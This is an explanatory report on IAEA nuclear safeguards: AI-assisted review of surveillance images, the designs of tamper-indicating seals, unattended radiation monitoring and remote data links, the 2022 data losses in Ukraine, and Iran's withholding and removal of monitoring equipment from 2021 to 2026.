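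It appears in a workshop summary that the department intended to use in drafting its internal AI policies, and is not a binding rule. Two of the workshop's reasons for it were distorted training data and systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain, and better software could ease both concerns. The workshop also held that the department must keep human control of its findings and conclusions. Greater accuracy would not remove that requirement, because governments need someone who can answer for a finding. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, made a similar point at a symposium on AI and nuclear energy, where he said, according to NEI Magazine, that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right and impartial".

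A year after the workshop, the department made AI one of its strategic initiatives, called "SGAi". The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a programme to find uses for AI and deploy it, with policies and procedures for responsible use. The programme's main aim is efficiency, which the department expects will also make safeguards more effective. That will happen only if inspectors spend the hours they save on other verification work.

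Money limits this work because the IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on extra contributions from member states and other partners. The department lists AI tools for verification and staff training in AI among its 17 most urgent needs for outside support.

Keeping the software reliable after it is introduced will also take work, because a model may get worse when an operator changes the lamps or buys a new type of cask. The programme for the IAEA's November 2026 symposium, *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026), listed the oversight and "lifecycle management" of AI tools as a topic alongside their deployment.

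### How much more to automate

The most obvious argument for going further is workload. The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field. If each of its 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 74 million pictures a year, or 268,000 per inspector. Sceptics can reply that most of these would show nothing happening, and that simple filters already remove them. Reviewers spend their hours on busy halls, where objects that resemble casks are also most common. But the IAEA's reported savings come from facilities in Canada, where the review workload is heavy, so the gain does not seem to be confined to easy cases.

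Software also does not get tired, whereas a person can fail to report a flask that is on the screen, as happened in the 2011 test. But checking hundreds of false alarms is tiring too, and an inspector who has received correct drafts for a year may start accepting them without looking closely. The IAEA could measure this by planting events in routine reviews, as the 2011 researchers did, if it kept the altered pictures separate from the real evidence.

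Another reason to use software is speed. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, note that a growing number of facilities need their data analysed in near real time, which is difficult to do manually. Servers could flag an undeclared cask on the day the pictures arrive instead of at the next review. This requires the state to have agreed to remote data transmission and someone at the IAEA to be available to check the flagged images.

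One reason for caution is that relevant training data are hard to obtain and may be biased, while the IAEA must ensure that its methods are technically sound and unbiased (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*). If most training pictures came from Canada, the software might detect undeclared movements more reliably there than elsewhere, and the IAEA would unintentionally check some states more closely than others. The performance of human reviewers also varies, and validating the software at each facility should reveal the largest differences in how well it works.

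A state might also learn what the software looks for and avoid it. The January 2025 workshop suggested using multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, to detect unexpected movements. An inspector could type a description of an object instead of relying on a model trained to recognise only casks. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried such tools on pictures from a training exercise. They processed the pictures overnight and presented the results on the last day. The participants liked being able to search by text, which is encouraging evidence that people would use the tools, but it is little help in judging whether the tools would find a cask that someone had tried to hide.

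Much of the disagreement is about whether the inspector should review the pictures before or after she sees the software's draft list. If she reviews them first and then compares her list with the software's, the IAEA gets two independent readings but saves no time. Starting from the draft is faster, but her reading is then no longer independent. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for routine transfers at plants with seals and radiation detectors as well as cameras. The IAEA could still have inspectors review a random share of cases unaided and use those reviews to estimate how much the software misses.

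## Checking seals in the field and in Vienna

A cask can cross a reactor hall between two camera pictures, but nobody should be able to open a well-sealed cask without leaving a trace. According to a 2022 IAEA guide, inspectors fit seals to containers of nuclear material, critical plant equipment and the IAEA's own instruments. Wire cutters will remove most seals, but the removal leaves evidence. The types of seal differ mainly in who can read that evidence and how soon.

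### The metal cap seal

The IAEA began using the metal cap seal in 1966, adapting a design of the US tax authority, according to Richter. The seal is about the size of a coin and has a copper cap that snaps onto a base.

Before a seal goes into the field, staff at headquarters put solder inside it, scratch the surface and photograph the result. The random marks give each seal its own pattern. An inspector then runs a wire through the lid or door, secures both ends inside the base and snaps on the cap. The closed seal hides the pattern, so a forger would have to open it to see what to copy.

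Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the inner surface with the photograph. If the patterns differ, somebody has swapped the seal. It is harder to tell whether somebody opened the original and closed it again. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia National Laboratories, told Nuclear Engineering International that examiners touch and study each seal for anything that worries them, and called this "relatively subjective".

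She estimated that the work occupies about two staff. If they examine all of the roughly 18,000 metal seals the IAEA uses in a year, they have about 12 minutes for each. *Automated Image Acquisition System for the Verification of Copper Brass Seal Images* (2014) describes a system that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built to photograph returned seals. When the Centre built it, the Commission's inspectorate was checking about 20,000 seals a year by eye.

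In 1977 the IAEA acknowledged that the main drawback of the metal seal is that an inspector in the field cannot detect a counterfeit. Suppose someone cuts off a seal, opens the container and fits a good copy. The inspector sees an intact wire and finds nothing wrong. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a seal takes three weeks to reach an examiner, the IAEA could take up to 111 days to discover the swap, and 66 on average.

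### Seals that inspectors can check on the spot

Checking the seal at the plant would reduce those figures to 90 and 45 days. Both exceed the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, so inspectors would still need to visit frequently.

The Cobra seal uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the bundle then produces a pattern of bright and dark spots, which she photographs. At the next visit, she takes another photograph and compares the two. To hide a cut in the loop, someone would have to rejoin the fibres so that the same spots lit up. A Cobra seal costs about $100, compared with perhaps a dollar for the materials in a metal seal, and takes longer to fit. The IAEA uses about 1,200 a year, according to Richter.

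In 2022, the IAEA presented the field-verifiable passive seal, a cheaper way to check seals on site. It has patterns etched into its aluminium and polycarbonate parts, and inspectors can fit it without tools. A handheld reader takes three reference photographs and sends them to the IAEA with the seal's location. At a later visit, the reader takes new photographs for comparison. According to the IAEA, the reader also automatically logs who attached and checked the seal, where and when, a record staff previously had to keep by hand.

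The inspector therefore learns of a swapped or damaged seal while she is still at the plant, so she can question the operator and examine the container before anyone has had weeks to remove evidence. She still has to judge whether damage to the wire came from tampering or from ordinary plant work.

Replacing the metal seal has been slow. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and ease of use. In August 2025, the IAEA was still phasing in the new seal.

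### Electronic seals

An electronic seal also records when someone opened it. It monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs the date and time whenever the loop opens or closes. It also logs any opening of its own case. An early model called VACOSS could store only ten loop events, and in 1998 the IAEA required future seals to store 1,000.

These seals suit containers that a plant has to open between visits, because the operator can close the loop again. The inspector compares the seal's log with the operator's declaration. If the log shows that the loop was open for 40 minutes on the afternoon of day 37, and the operator declared that staff were loading a flask then, the two records agree, and a camera may also show the flask. An opening at three in the morning with no declared work is an anomaly, and the log doesn't record why the loop was opened.

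Some electronic seals can also report remotely. The IAEA's 1977 prototype displayed a code that changed over time in a sequence known only to the inspector. The inspector could telephone or telex the operator and ask for the current reading. Modern seals can send authenticated data over a network, so staff in Vienna can learn of an opening the same day if someone is watching for it. The newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

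| Seal | How the IAEA detects an opening or swap | How soon | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | The inspector looks for a cut wire; an examiner in Vienna compares the inner surface with a photograph | After the seal returns to Vienna, unless the damage is visible on site | Whether marks come from tampering or wear |
| Cobra | The inspector compares two light patterns | At the next visit | Whether damage to the loop is innocent |
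| Field-verifiable passive | The inspector uses a reader to compare photographs | At the next visit | Whether damage to the seal or wire is innocent |
| Electronic | The seal logs the opening | At the next visit, or the same day with remote reporting | Whether the opening fits the declared work |

### What an intact seal leaves open

Somebody might leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container. Nuclear Engineering International explained in 1999 that inspectors must examine the container, the wire and the seal to establish that the material is undisturbed. The container is often the hardest of the three to check. Plants choose their own casks and vaults, so the IAEA has to verify many designs that it does not own.

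In 2024, inspectors in Canada used a laser-mapping system to verify casks of spent fuel. By the end of that year, the IAEA had also installed "laser curtains" at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask inside it.

Even if the container is sound, continuity of knowledge depends on the measurements inspectors made before sealing it, because a seal preserves any mistake in them. Suppose each of the 40 cans of plutonium oxide in the room from the first section should hold 2 kilograms of plutonium, so that four cans contain one significant quantity. If the operator had already replaced four cans with dummies of the right weight, and inspectors measured ten cans at random with a radiation detector, they would have a 30% chance of choosing no dummies. In that case, they would seal the room with the dummies inside,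 and every later check would correctly find the seal intact.

### Why the IAEA replaces old designs

Seals also become less secure with age. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) argue in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that leaving a seal in place longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack on it, and that keeping a design in service longer gives an adversary more time to exploit any weakness found in it. They recommend periodically replacing individual seals and updating the technology. The metal seal had been in use for more than 45 years by the time of their paper.

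The IAEA had already been looking for a replacement for the metal seal for many years, and Richter mentions research on ceramic and glass seal bodies. In 2020, when inspectors were distributing and checking more than 15,000 metal seals a year, the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* invited companies and individuals to propose a better one. The agency published about 40 requirements, including that the new seal be checkable in the field and show tampering more clearly. It was developing its field-verifiable seal at the same time.

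White and colleagues at Sandia used the same requirements to design a seal that turns black when air gets in, so an inspector could recognise an attack without interpreting faint scratches. But of 83 prototypes, one changed colour without any tampering and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wire. In a later batch, every seal with the soft plugs needed for the wire darkened with age, and after three or four months looked as if someone had attacked it. Such a seal would be useless on a container that inspectors visit once a year, because they would have to measure the contents again every time.

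### When a seal breaks

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. If only one in a thousand had come back damaged, it would have had about 28 cases to resolve, and accidents would probably explain most of them. It therefore investigates a broken seal before drawing a conclusion.

The operator may report a damaged seal, an inspector may find it, or an electronic seal may log the damage. The state may also have to file a special report. The IAEA asks the operator what happened and when, and compares the answer with camera images, detector data and plant records. A picture of a forklift catching the seal's wire would make an accident a much more likely explanation, but it would not show what happened to the contents afterwards. Inspectors have to measure the material again unless a second seal or a camera covered the whole time the seal was broken.

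In 2011, the IAEA had to deal with a broken seal at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant fed uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated, through centrifuges to enrich it. The seal was in the area where staff connected cylinders to feed uranium in and withdraw the product. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), inspectors verified the plant's whole inventory between 15 October and 8 November. The Director General had mentioned the broken seal in a report before September. On 8 November, he told the Board that the IAEA was still evaluating the inventory results and would assess the consequences of the breakage afterward.

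The case had therefore been open for more than two months, and checking the inventory alone took over three weeks. The Director General informed the Board, but did not accuse Iran of diversion or declare the matter closed. In most countries, a single broken seal would probably not be reported to the Board, but he was already reporting to it regularly on Iran.

Taking a new inventory gives strong evidence of whether any stock is missing. Iran estimated that Natanz had produced 4,922 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride since 2007. Assuming an enrichment of 3.4%, that contained about 113 kilograms of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities. Removing one significant quantity would have meant taking two thirds of everything the plant had produced, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss.

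An inventory is weaker evidence about secret production, because someone could feed undeclared uranium through the plant and remove the product before the count. The IAEA concluded, partly from environmental samples, that Natanz had operated as declared. But it had results only for samples taken up to 6 March, which could not rule out undeclared activity after that date.

The same report describes the planned removal of a seal. Iran wrote to the IAEA on 11 October and moved two cylinders from Natanz to its Fordow plant on 17 October. On 24 October, the IAEA detached the seal from one of them, and the cylinder was then fixed in place at the feeding station. The IAEA's record had no gap because the agency removed the seal itself and knew where the cylinder went next.

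If measurements match the declaration and nothing contradicts the operator's explanation, inspectors can fit a new seal and start a new record. If material is missing or something contradicts the explanation, their findings go to the state evaluation group and the department's managers, and the Director General can take the case to the Board. Inspectors can do none of this if they cannot reach the seal, as happened at Iran's bombed enrichment sites after the strikes of June 2025.

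### Who fits the seal and who checks it

An inspector who checks a metal seal in the field cannot certify her own work. She can report that the wire and container look sound, but a small staff in Vienna checks the seal's identity after it is returned. This separation protects against both honest mistakes and pressure from a state. To hide a swapped seal, an inspector would need help from an examiner or a way to alter the reference photograph. The examiner also relies on the inspector to check the container, which the examiner never sees.

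The field-verifiable seal makes this separation optional, because the inspector who attached a seal could also check it at the next visit. The reader's log would show this, and staff in Vienna could compare the photographs again, but the IAEA would need a rule to make sure that someone did. A simple rule would be to send a different inspector for the second visit and have staff in Vienna recheck a random share of the photographs.

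Electronic seals can even be handled by the operator, whose declarations the IAEA is testing. Nuclear Engineering International described an arrangement in which the operator attached or detached VACOSS seals in front of a camera, without an inspector present. The IAEA could later compare the images with the seal's log. This saves an inspector a visit, but if the camera fails, the IAEA loses its independent view of what the operator did.

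Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel could make such arrangements routine. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), seals would go onto transport casks at one site and come off at another about once a day for several decades. At one cask per working day, inspectors would have to attend about 250 sealings and 250 removals a year, which the paper describes as too great a burden.

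If operators also verify the seals, the IAEA needs a record that operators can read but not forge. A seal can sign its log as the cameras sign their pictures, and operators can check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. An operator could then confirm that a seal was intact before removing it, and the IAEA could check the same signed log in Vienna.

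## Radiation detectors that run without inspectors and send data to Vienna

A cask full of spent fuel can look the same on camera as an empty one, and inspectors can't tell from an intact seal what is behind it. Radiation detectors help provide this missing information. According to Fournier, the IAEA had about 160 unattended monitoring systems in more than 40 countries in 2016, with some 700 detectors and sensors. These systems record without an inspector present, so they suit places where fuel moves too often for anyone to watch or where radiation keeps inspectors out.

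### Counting fuel bundles at a CANDU reactor

The operator of a light-water reactor has to shut it down to remove fuel, and a shutdown is hard to hide. The operator of a CANDU reactor refuels it several times a day while it is running. The fuel comes in bundles about half a metre long, and a spent bundle typically contains about 70 grams of plutonium. A significant quantity would take roughly 115 bundles, so losing one matters little, but losing one a day would add up to that amount in under four months. The IAEA therefore counts the bundles at two points on their way to the spent-fuel pond.

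The first count takes place at the reactor. One machine pushes fresh bundles into a fuel channel while another receives the spent ones at the far end. Spent fuel gives off intense neutron and gamma radiation, so readings from nearby detectors jump as bundles leave the core. Together, these detectors are called the core discharge monitor. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* describes tests at the Bruce power station in Ontario of whether such signals were clear enough to count bundles.

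The second instrument, the bundle counter, monitors the port through which bundles pass into the pond. Detectors in a row respond one after another, and the order shows which way a bundle is going. *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer* points out that operators sometimes send bundles back from the pond to the reactor. The IAEA needs to count those too.

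Suppose the operator's record for one day lists 16 spent bundles, eight from each of two channels. If the discharge monitor also counts 16 but the bundle counter counts 15, the last bundle may still be in the fuelling machine, and the bundle counter should register one extra the next day. If it doesn't, either an instrument miscounted or a bundle went somewhere other than the pond, and the inspector has to check the raw signals and the camera images. If both instruments count 16 but the operator recorded eight, the inspector has to ask the operator whether somebody made a careless entry or discharged fuel without declaring it.

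Software does much of the counting and matching. The IAEA's Integrated Review and Analysis Package (IRAP) merges the results of the two instruments, but it performed poorly at some CANDU plants that unload fuel by the fuel separator method, which makes individual bundles hard to pick out in the discharge signal. Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl (2021), in *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator*, tried several kinds of machine learning on these signals. A neural network gave good results but needed a lot of computing power. Decision trees did at least as well. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether the neutron count rose by more than a set amount, so a person can follow how the program reached its answer.

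The IAEA team chose the decision tree and reported that the new methods counted bundles over 20% more efficiently than traditional ones. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many bundles the program still miscounts.

After about five years in the pond, the fuel goes to a dry store, usually within a few kilometres. The IAEA mounts a battery-powered neutron detector on the transport cask to check that nobody changes the contents on the way. The detector can run for up to eight weeks without servicing. At the store, gamma detectors record the fuel going into a concrete silo while cameras watch the transfer.

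### Measuring plutonium at Rokkasho

The IAEA can count items only at the entrance to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Inside, the plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, which flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Fournier gives the plant's capacity as 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, a significant quantity would pass through about every nine hours. Whitlock and Trask (2011) described reprocessing plants as the IAEA's biggest challenge in accounting for flowing material.

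Even at a much smaller plutonium fuel plant at Tokai-mura, also in Japan, the IAEA could not account for 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator spent two years and $100 million, and took the plant apart, before it could account for all but 10 kilograms.

The IAEA therefore measures continuously at Rokkasho. It has more than 20 specially designed systems there, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors, many of them in areas too radioactive for people. The systems send their readings over a dedicated network to an IAEA inspection centre at the plant.

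Continuous measurement quickly exposes a large theft. At full capacity, about 22 kilograms of plutonium would pass through on an average day, with an uncertainty of 0.22 kilograms if the measurements are good to 1%. The loss of 8 kilograms in a day would be obvious. But a thief could take 0.22 kilograms a day and have nearly 8 kilograms after 36 days. Whether the IAEA noticed would depend on the kind of error in its measurements:

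random errors, which partly cancel: 0.22 × √36 ≈ 1.3 kg

a constant error in one direction, which adds up: 0.22 × 36 ≈ 7.9 kg

In the first case, the missing plutonium would stand out. In the second, an instrument that always read 1% too high could hide the whole theft, and more frequent readings would not help.

Finding that second kind of error requires inspectors. They check the instruments' calibration and sample the solutions for chemical analysis, some of it done in an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japan. They also compare the readings with the operator's accounts, check that the pipework still matches the declared design, and verify the inventory when the plant stops for stocktaking. The IAEA's model agreement would allow 30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,700 inspector-days a year at such a plant. That is about seven people a day, or two or three per eight-hour shift, which is enough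 to investigate odd readings but far too few to watch every tank.

### What the network carries

Most plants have no inspection centre, so either inspectors collect the recordings on their next visit or the equipment sends them to Vienna by remote data transmission. The IAEA monitored 137 facilities remotely in 2018 (IAEA, 2020). By early 2022 the network covered 148 facilities in 33 states, according to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022—2023* (2022). Traffic had doubled in three years to about a terabyte a month, mainly because newer cameras produce larger files. The agency considered the network manageable but found it harder to write software to process so much varied data.

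Radiation readings need the same protection as pictures, perhaps more, because a forged list of numbers has no visible flaws. Equipment at the plant therefore signs them too, and an encrypted channel carries them to headquarters. The signature doesn't protect the raw signal as it travels along a cable from the detector to a cabinet, so somebody could feed a false signal into that cable. In 2022 the IAEA was preparing to test devices that send a pulse down the cable and analyse the echo, which changes if anyone cuts or splices the cable.

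If the clocks in a camera and a detector differ by ten minutes, an inspector may match a burst of radiation with the wrong picture. At an October 2002 workshop summarised in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems*, equipment developers were already comparing secure time sources with ordinary clocks that drift.

The IAEA distinguishes two kinds of data on the network. Safeguards data are what an instrument recorded, such as neutron counts, images or the time a seal was opened. State-of-health data show whether the instrument was working, for instance whether it had power or its case had been opened. Participants in the 2002 workshop called state of health a "growing concern" and urged a standard format for it. They also debated how to keep outsiders from learning whether a device was running, since knowing that a camera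 had failed would help anyone planning to move material in secret.

With remote transmission, inspectors don't have to travel just to collect recordings. State-of-health data also save some maintenance trips, because technicians can diagnose faults from Vienna. When the Covid-19 pandemic forced the IAEA to cancel or delay many trips, the instruments kept recording, and the agency later recovered the data from plants without a network link.

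### Combining radiation and images

Inspectors use IRAP and the camera review software to read radiation data alongside pictures. In 2022 the IAEA was extending another system, CASCADE, to store operators' declarations and link them to the instrument data.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a more ambitious method in *Towards the Integrated Review of Safeguards Surveillance Data* (2006). Software would first detect events in each instrument's data separately, then revise those detections according to whether the whole sequence was plausible. It would learn a plant's usual sequences, perhaps from old review reports.

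A simplified example shows how one instrument can correct another. Suppose image software puts the chance that an object at the hatch is a loaded flask at 60%. A detector beside the hatch responds to 95% of loaded flasks and to 2% of other objects. If it responds, the chance becomes:

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.02) ≈ 99%

If the detector does not respond, the chance falls to about 7%, and the software would probably drop the event. That is the right decision for a drum of tools, but somebody smuggling out spent fuel might have added shielding to block the detector. Learned sequences carry a similar risk because old reports mostly describe ordinary operations. The software could mistake the unusual steps of a diversion for a faulty reading and correct them. Inspectors would need access to the original detections as well as the revised ones.

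The IAEA built the Near Real Time System to check complex plants faster. It compares instrument data with the operator's declaration while the operator waits, then sends a "proceed" or "hold" message within 2 to 48 hours. The first version went into use in 2020 at a spent fuel store at Chernobyl, and the IAEA planned others for Rokkasho and for Finland's underground repository.

The IAEA can use this data when casks are welded shut, because it has to settle any doubt about the fuel before the operator closes the cask for good. With most unattended monitoring, inspectors learn of a problem after it has happened, but a "hold" message can stop the next step. This works only if the operator must also wait when no message arrives. Otherwise, the operator could weld the cask because a link was broken or an inspector was absent.

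### The camera blackouts

Over about six years up to 2005, IAEA cameras had 12 blackouts of more than 30 hours each. The agency discovered them only when inspectors visited the sites and collected the recordings, which they had to do every 90 days. Henry Sokolski's *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* attributes these figures to an internal IAEA audit of May 2005. In 2008 he had cited an IAEA user requirements document for a secure global communications network, which J. Whichello and three co-authors completed on 6 May 2005. The requirements document looks like the original source. It was written to plan a network, so its writers had a reason to stress the failures that a network would reveal.

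The delay in finding the blackouts was more serious than how often they happened, since twelve long blackouts in six years is a small number for an agency with hundreds of cameras. Thirty hours is long enough to remove a flask from a reactor hall, and with visits every 90 days, a blackout would go unnoticed for an average of 45 days. Sokolski adds that routine inspections of light-water reactors can fall from four a year to one in states with an Additional Protocol. Without a network link, the average delay would then be six months.

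His 2025 slides repeat the 2005 finding in the present tense, that the IAEA cannot tell from day to day whether most of its remote sensors are on. In January 2006, IAEA staff told him that only about a third of the facilities with remote sensors had a near-real-time link, and that almost all of those were in countries with minimal proliferation risk. The network has grown since then, and by 2022 the IAEA had software that displayed the status of every remotely connected system. But equipment outside the network can still fail unnoticed until somebody visits.

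### Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia in 2022

Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site in Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its reactors had closed long before, but it still stored large amounts of spent fuel. On 8 March the IAEA announced that its monitoring systems there had stopped transmitting, according to AFP's *IAEA says loses contact with Chernobyl nuclear data systems* (2022). The site did not lose all external power until the next day, so that cannot have caused the failure. The IAEA's *Update 17* (2022) reported that by 10 March the agency had also lost the data from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and had not managed to restore either link.

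The IAEA could do little at Chernobyl until Russian forces withdrew on 31 March. Its inspectors and technicians visited on 26 and 27 April, upgraded the monitoring systems and set up new satellite links. Early in May, the IAEA said it had recovered all the data from the unattended systems at the site. It was soon receiving complete data from every monitored site in Ukraine for the first time in two months.

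The instruments had evidently kept recording after the link failed. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and it recovered the Chernobyl data in about two. If the occupation had lasted into the summer, the IAEA would have missed that deadline even if the instruments on site had recorded everything.

Zaporizhzhia, which remained under Russian control, resumed transmission in the spring but lost its link again on 30 May. Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022) reported that the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, restored the connection on 10 June with help from the telephone company Vodafone. The IAEA gives 12 June as the end of the interruption. The link failed again on 25 June and returned on 1 July.

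Energoatom said that protected servers at the plant had kept all the data from the first of these interruptions and then sent them to the IAEA. For nearly two weeks, the only copy may therefore have been in a building controlled by an occupying army. Digital signatures would have exposed any altered reading, but the IAEA would also have to check the timestamps for gaps to detect deleted readings.

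Inspectors still had to visit the plant after the link was restored. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only inspectors on site could verify the plant's nuclear material, and that the time between these checks could not exceed a set limit. The operator had recently refuelled two of the reactors, and inspectors had to verify the fuel before either could restart.

### "Nothing happened" and "nothing was recorded"

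An empty event list can mean that no fuel moved, that the instrument failed, or that the recording has not reached Vienna. The IAEA needs both kinds of data to determine which explanation is correct.

| Safeguards data | State-of-health data | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Steady low readings | Detector working throughout | Probably no fuel passed the detector |
| Readings of exactly zero | Detector fault | Nothing about that period |
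| None received | None received | Nothing yet; the plant may hold a complete record |
| Gap in the stored record | Power failure | Nothing, unless another instrument covered the gap |

A working radiation detector almost never reads zero for long, because background radiation produces a few counts. Those counts are useful evidence that the detector was on. Even the conclusion in the first row is only "probably" true, because a sheet of lead in front of the detector could block radiation from fuel moving past it without causing a fault.

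Chernobyl belongs in the third row, and the 2005 blackouts in the fourth. A state can also let the instruments run but withhold the recordings, as Iran did from 2021. The IAEA then cannot draw a conclusion until it receives them.

To tell these cases apart, technicians establish whether the instrument worked and when it stopped. The inspector responsible for the plant then decides whether the gap matters, as she does when pictures are missing. If a question remains, the IAEA takes it up with the state, and the state evaluation group considers it.

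In 2022 the IAEA planned to have its status software open repair tickets automatically and share equipment data with the system inspectors use to write their reports. A technician can close a ticket as soon as the camera works again, but the inspector still has to account for the hours it missed before she can report that nothing happened.

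## Iran from 2021 to 2026: withheld recordings, removed cameras and inspectors' visits

The IAEA lost data in Ukraine because a link failed, but in Iran the instruments worked and the government kept the recordings. Iran later asked the IAEA to remove much of the equipment, and since June 2025 it has also kept inspectors out of every nuclear site that Israel and the United States bombed.

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders connected by pipes in groups called cascades. By June 2025 it held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or about ten and a half significant quantities. Enrichment to 60% is a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons.

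### Two sets of equipment

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, gave the IAEA no right to keep cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because those parts are not nuclear material. Iran accepted the cameras under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal also added instruments that measured enrichment at Natanz and the flow at a plant making heavy water, which certain reactors need.

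The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to step back from its commitments a year later. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying them out altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified.

| Period | Monitoring under the safeguards agreement | Equipment added under the 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Continued | Kept recording, but Iran held the data |
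| June 2022 to May 2023 | Continued | In storage |
| May 2023 to June 2025 | Continued | Some cameras back in workshops, with Iran holding the data |
| Since June 2025 | None at the bombed sites, and interrupted elsewhere | No information from the workshops |

The IAEA could still monitor Iran's uranium after losing the deal's cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 28 February, estimated that Iran had 87.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had just verified 69.55 kilograms of it, about four fifths, in a store at Isfahan that was still under IAEA containment and surveillance. The figures for enriched uranium became less certain because inspectors could measure the main Natanz plant's product only after the operator had withdrawn it from the machinery. The larger loss was of information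 about the equipment that could make more enriched uranium.

### Recordings that Iran kept

On 21 February 2021 the IAEA and Iran agreed that the deal's monitoring equipment would keep running and that the data would stay in storage in Iran. Iran said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and would otherwise erase them. The IAEA hoped to use them to fill the gap in its knowledge if the deal was revived. The arrangement lasted 472 days.

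The first serious problem arose at Karaj, near Tehran, where the IAEA had four cameras in a workshop that made centrifuge parts. In June 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the building, and Iran removed the cameras. When it showed them to inspectors in September, one was wrecked and missing its storage medium, and another was severely damaged. Iranian officials were investigating whether the attackers had exploited the cameras, an idea the IAEA rejected. Inspectors could not install replacements until December, so the workshop went about six months without a working IAEA camera.

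The missing storage medium probably held the only copy of that camera's latest pictures. The attack may have destroyed the medium, or someone may have removed it. A digital signature cannot recover lost pictures. If the camera had sent each picture to Vienna as it was taken, the IAEA would have had images up to the moment of the attack.

Iran then set up workshops elsewhere. Inspectors installed cameras in one at Isfahan in January 2022. On 12 April they finished installing cameras at Natanz, the day before production was due to start there. The Natanz cameras ran for about eight weeks.

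### The removals of June 2022

On 8 June 2022, the IAEA Board passed a resolution criticising Iran's cooperation. The same day, Iran asked the IAEA to remove the monitoring equipment installed under the nuclear deal. From 9 to 11 June, IAEA staff removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow instruments at the heavy water plant. They stored everything at the sites under IAEA seals.

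In its February 2023 report, the IAEA set out what it could still recover if Iran returned to the deal. For the period up to June 2022, it would have to confirm that the recordings were genuine and complete and compare them with declarations Iran had yet to make. It would also need Iran's production records and further inspections to check them. It had no recordings for the months after the removals.

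The IAEA concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main components (rotors and bellows), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It would have to establish a new baseline, and even then it could not rule out that Iran had earlier produced significantly more than inspectors had seen.

Inspectors can repair a gap in the record of a uranium store by measuring the uranium again, but recounting works less well for a centrifuge workshop, because they can count only what Iran chooses to show. If the workshops had made 1,000 centrifuges during the gap and Iran declared 800, inspectors would count 800 and find nothing wrong. The other 200 would be enough for a small secret cascade, since the two cascades that produced uranium enriched to 60% at Iran's Fordow plant had 166 centrifuges each.

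The withheld recordings did not reduce this uncertainty. In June 2026, more than five years after the arrangement began, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges. Reinstalling cameras had not helped either. Grossi told the Board in June 2023 that the IAEA had reinstalled some at centrifuge workshops the month before (IAEA, 2023), but the agency's next quarterly report on the deal noted that by September it still had no access to their recordings (IAEA, 2023).

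The usefulness of recordings to an inspectorate therefore depends more on whether the host can refuse to hand them over than on where they are stored. Iran was using its copy as leverage over sanctions, whereas Ukraine wanted the IAEA to have the data stored at Chernobyl, and the agency later recovered all of it.

Even withheld recordings may have discouraged cheating for the first 15 months, because a revived deal would have exposed any undeclared production in front of the cameras. The effect would have weakened as a revival became less likely, and once the cameras were in storage there was no new evidence for Iran to fear. Delay also puts evidence at risk. Some of the removed equipment was stored at Natanz, which Israel and the United States later bombed.

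### Fordow in January 2023

In November 2022, Iran declared that it would join two cascades at Fordow, its enrichment plant inside a mountain, to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that it was doing so. One cascade had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure, and the 60% uranium came out of the other. Three days later, the IAEA told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. The agency's visits included unannounced inspections, which can take place within two hours of notification.

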